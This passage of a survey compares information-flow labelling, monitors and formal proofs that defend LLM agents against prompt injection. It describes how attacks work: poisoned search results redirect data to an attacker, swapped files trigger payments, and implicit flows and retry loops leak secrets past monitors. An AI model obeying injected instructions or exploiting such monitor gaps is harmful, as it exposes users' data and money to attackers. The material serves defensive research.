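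The labels in this test were unusually good because Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A company deploying an agent wouldn't have a list of future attacks to work from.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks with little reduction in completed tasks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, reran CaMeL on the banking tasks and found that the loss depends on whether the policy checks are on. With GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks without the checks and 37.5% with them.

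Garby and colleagues also found that about two thirds of the banking attacks need a tool that the plan for the user's task would never include. Fixing the plan in advance usually stops these attacks without labels, so a high safety score on this benchmark is only partial evidence that label tracking works. A fixed plan can still fail, however. When the user asked CaMeL to follow the instructions in a file, the planner twice wrote a program that could carry out any instructions it contained, and the attack succeeded without policy checks.

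### Dropping labels that made no difference

Another remedy is to ignore the labels of inputs that the model didn't need. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, first run the model on everything and record its answer, y. They then test whether the answer remains about as likely when the model sees only the trusted documents:

U(y, all documents) − U(y, trusted documents only) ≤ λ

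Here U measures how well the model predicts the answer's words, and λ is the loss the developer will tolerate. If the condition holds, the system runs the model again on the trusted documents alone and returns the new answer with the label T. For example, if a trusted and an untrusted website both give New York's population as about 8 million, the system can answer from the trusted site and drop the untrusted label.

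The test removes all the untrusted documents at once, so it avoids the mistake of testing one app at a time when three apps carry the same message. In 40 agent conversations, the method found a less strict label than the comparison method in over 85% of cases. It was less accurate on pairs of news articles. With a small Llama-2 model, it relaxed 57% of the labels it could have relaxed, and about 23% of the labels it relaxed should have stayed strict.

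Such mistakes don't produce a falsely trusted answer, because the second run never sees the untrusted documents. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes the method as giving up some soundness for usefulness, which seems too harsh for the version with a second run. An attacker can't choose the content of a trusted answer, but can influence whether there is one by changing the first answer so that the test fails. The output then stays untrusted, and the monitor blocks the next action.

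Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, use a similar counterfactual test to audit logs after the agent has finished. Their tool, NeuroTaint, looks for three kinds of influence:

- Untrusted text reaches a tool call directly, perhaps after the model has paraphrased it.
- Untrusted text changes which tool the agent calls, without appearing in the call.
- The agent stores untrusted text in memory and uses it in a later session.

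For the second kind, NeuroTaint removes or alters the suspect source and checks whether the agent would still have made the call. In one example, a poisoned search result made an agent send its research to an attacker's address instead of running code. What the agent sent did not need to contain any of the attack's wording.

In 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks, NeuroTaint found 93.5% of the real flows, and 92% of the flows it reported were real. Its F1 score, which combines these two rates, was 0.928, against 0.522 for FIDES. But NeuroTaint's team built the benchmark around the kinds of flow it targets. FIDES is designed to block unsafe calls rather than identify their sources, and a monitor that blocks too much can still be safe. NeuroTaint misses about one real flow in 15 and reports the others only after they have happened.

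*GIF* (2026) measures how strongly an input passage influences a model's output by slightly changing the model's internal representation of the passage and recording how much the output probabilities shift. A policy can then ignore weak influences, but someone has to choose the threshold, as with any cap in bits.

### Labels for files and websites

FIDES and CaMeL track data between tools whose effects are known in advance. Coding agents also run shell commands, which can start other programs and open files not named in the command. Flowsh therefore monitors each command as it runs, and labels it with the join of the conversation's label and the labels of every file it opens and every website it contacts. It holds back file changes until the policy check is complete, and checks network requests before sending them. It also stores labels with the files, so the labels carry over to later sessions.

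Flowsh's developers tested it with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office tasks and 19 attacks, running each three times. They assumed that once an attacker's text reaches the model, the attacker controls everything the model writes, so the result doesn't depend on how well this model resists prompt injection. In one condition, an ideal approver decided on every action that a defence couldn't guarantee to be safe. The other condition had no approver, so Flowsh and basic label tracking blocked such actions.

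| Defence | Tasks completed, with approver | Approvals per completed task | Tasks completed, no approver | Successful attacks, no approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox that allows everything | 96% | 6.7 | 94% | 100% |
| Standard sandbox | 76% | 5.7 | 76% | 8% |
| Strict sandbox | 47% | 0 | 47% | 0% |
| Basic label tracking | 61% | 1.8 | 35% | 0% |
| Flowsh | 88% | 1.2 | 59% | 0% |

Without an approver, Flowsh completed all 18 runs that used only trusted data, but only 12 of the 33 that involved untrusted data. Label creep is therefore still a problem. Flowsh treats a file as fully read if a command opens it, and it gives everything from a site such as GitHub the same label, whoever wrote it. Flowsh increased the running time of completed tasks by 17% to 34%.

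### What the proofs guarantee

Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES's form of label tracking can enforce *explicit secrecy*. This means that if two starting states contain the same public data but different secrets, any given sequence of steps must have the same effect on the public data in both. The definition doesn't cover what an observer could learn from which sequence the agent chose. For example, an agent might read a secret email and look up the weather once if it mentions a merger and twice if it doesn't, so anyone who can count the lookups learns whether the email mentions a merger.

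They accept this gap because full noninterference would forbid nearly every publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret. The gap affects their rule for consequential actions less, because that rule also checks the label of the decision to make the call.

Garby and colleagues found a related leak in CaMeL. Suppose a program starts with two public variables, *rich* and *temp*, both true. If a secret bank balance is above a threshold, the program sets *temp* to false. If *temp* is still true, it sets *rich* to false. It then sends an email if *rich* is true. When the balance is high, the program skips the instruction that changes *rich*, so CaMeL never labels *rich* as secret. CaMeL therefore allows the email, which reveals that the balance is high.

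To rule out such leaks, Garby and colleagues designed the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents in which every value and conversation carries a label. They proved a form of probabilistic noninterference for every program that doesn't use endorsement, including programs that a model writes and runs during execution. The proof is in Lean, so a computer has checked it.

For integrity, the theorem compares two runs that differ only in their untrusted inputs. Let P(y) and Q(y) be the probabilities of each trusted outcome y in the two runs, and let p and q be the probabilities that each run never finishes, which includes runs that the monitor stops. Then

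½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)| ≤ ½ (p + q)

If both runs always finish, the right side is 0 and untrusted data can't change the probability of any trusted outcome. Otherwise, some influence is possible. Suppose an agent reading a harmless email makes a payment half the time and declines half the time. An attacker's email crashes every run that would have declined. The probability of payment is still ½, the probability of declining falls from ½ to 0, and q is ½. Both sides equal ¼, so the example is consistent with the theorem.

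But if the software restarts crashed runs until one finishes, the agent will always end up paying. Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL's retry loop runs outside its label tracking, which could let an attacker extract a secret one bit at a time. Their own agent, Randori, retries only in a practice phase with artificial data.

With policy enforcement always on, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks using GPT-5.2, twice the share that CaMeL completed with checks on. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded. Some of the completed tasks depended on endorsement, which the planner can write into its program before seeing any untrusted data. Endorsement gives up the integrity guarantee, but a second theorem shows that it can't be used to leak secrets. In both successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill as a file instructed, and the attacker had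 replaced the file's contents. Labels couldn't reveal the switch, because a false bill gets the same label as a real one in the same untrusted file.

In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) considers noninterference the wrong standard for such agents, because a useful agent has to let untrusted content influence what it does. Dongol compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys untrusted text. The agent is secure if it has no leaks that the reference agent lacks. Under stated assumptions about the attack, one sufficient defence is to permanently remove, as soon as the agent first reads untrusted data, every tool that injected text could make it call.

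*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) restricts outcomes rather than influence. A contract lists conditions that must hold at all times, such as "the agent has sent the passport only to the consulate" or "total spending is at most €2,000". With each tool call, the agent must supply a formal proof that the call preserves these conditions, and a separate program checks the proof before running the call. If a malicious email asks for the passport, no valid proof exists, so the agent cannot send it.

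Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the conditions hold throughout execution for any agent, even a hostile one. People still have to trust the proof checker, the software that isolates the agent, and the descriptions of what each tool does. The guarantee is also narrower than noninterference, because a malicious email may still influence which hotel the agent books if the hotel meets the contract's conditions.

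### The person who reads the summary

All these guarantees apply to variables inside a system with declared inputs and tools. They can protect a bank transfer or a configuration file, or a stored reward if the agent can reach it only through monitored tools. A reader's opinion is outside the system, and these methods are designed to let text through to the reader.

In the Slack example, FIDES keeps the emails from changing who receives the summary, but an instruction in one of them could still lead the quarantined model to write an empty or misleading summary. Costa and colleagues acknowledge this, and they don't count attacks that change only the text as successful injections. Their policies also treat replies to the user as inconsequential, whereas a ban on influencing opinions would need to treat them as consequential.

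*SPA* (2026) moves the boundary closer to the reader by checking everything the agent displays against a policy, as if the screen were another tool. This would protect the reader's opinion of the tax only if the assistant could reach the reader solely through the screen, with no colleague passing on its messages. The monitor would also have to treat the assistant itself as a possible source of harm. Costa and colleagues assume the model is trustworthy and only the data it reads may be hostile. Under that assumption, propaganda the assistant writes from trusted news gets the label T and reaches the reader. If the monitor labelled the assistant's own words U, a policy that displays only trusted text would block every message.

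The developer would therefore need an endorsement step that passes information and stops manipulation. Restricting the assistant to a few possible answers doesn't achieve this, because "the tax is a bad idea" can be one of them. A second model could judge each message, but a proof can't guarantee that its judgement is correct. *PerMIT* (2026) proves integrity theorems for agents with long-term memory, but states that one theorem assumes sound endorsement, which a language model acting as verifier can violate. Proof-carrying contracts allow the parties to appoint a model as an expert whose verdict is treated as true. The proof would then guarantee that the expert had approved every message, but an approved message could still change the reader's mind.

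Labels can still protect the reader from third parties who try to use the assistant. If the screen accepts only text derived from approved news sites, a lobbyist who plants instructions on another site can't use the assistant to show the reader an argument about the tax.
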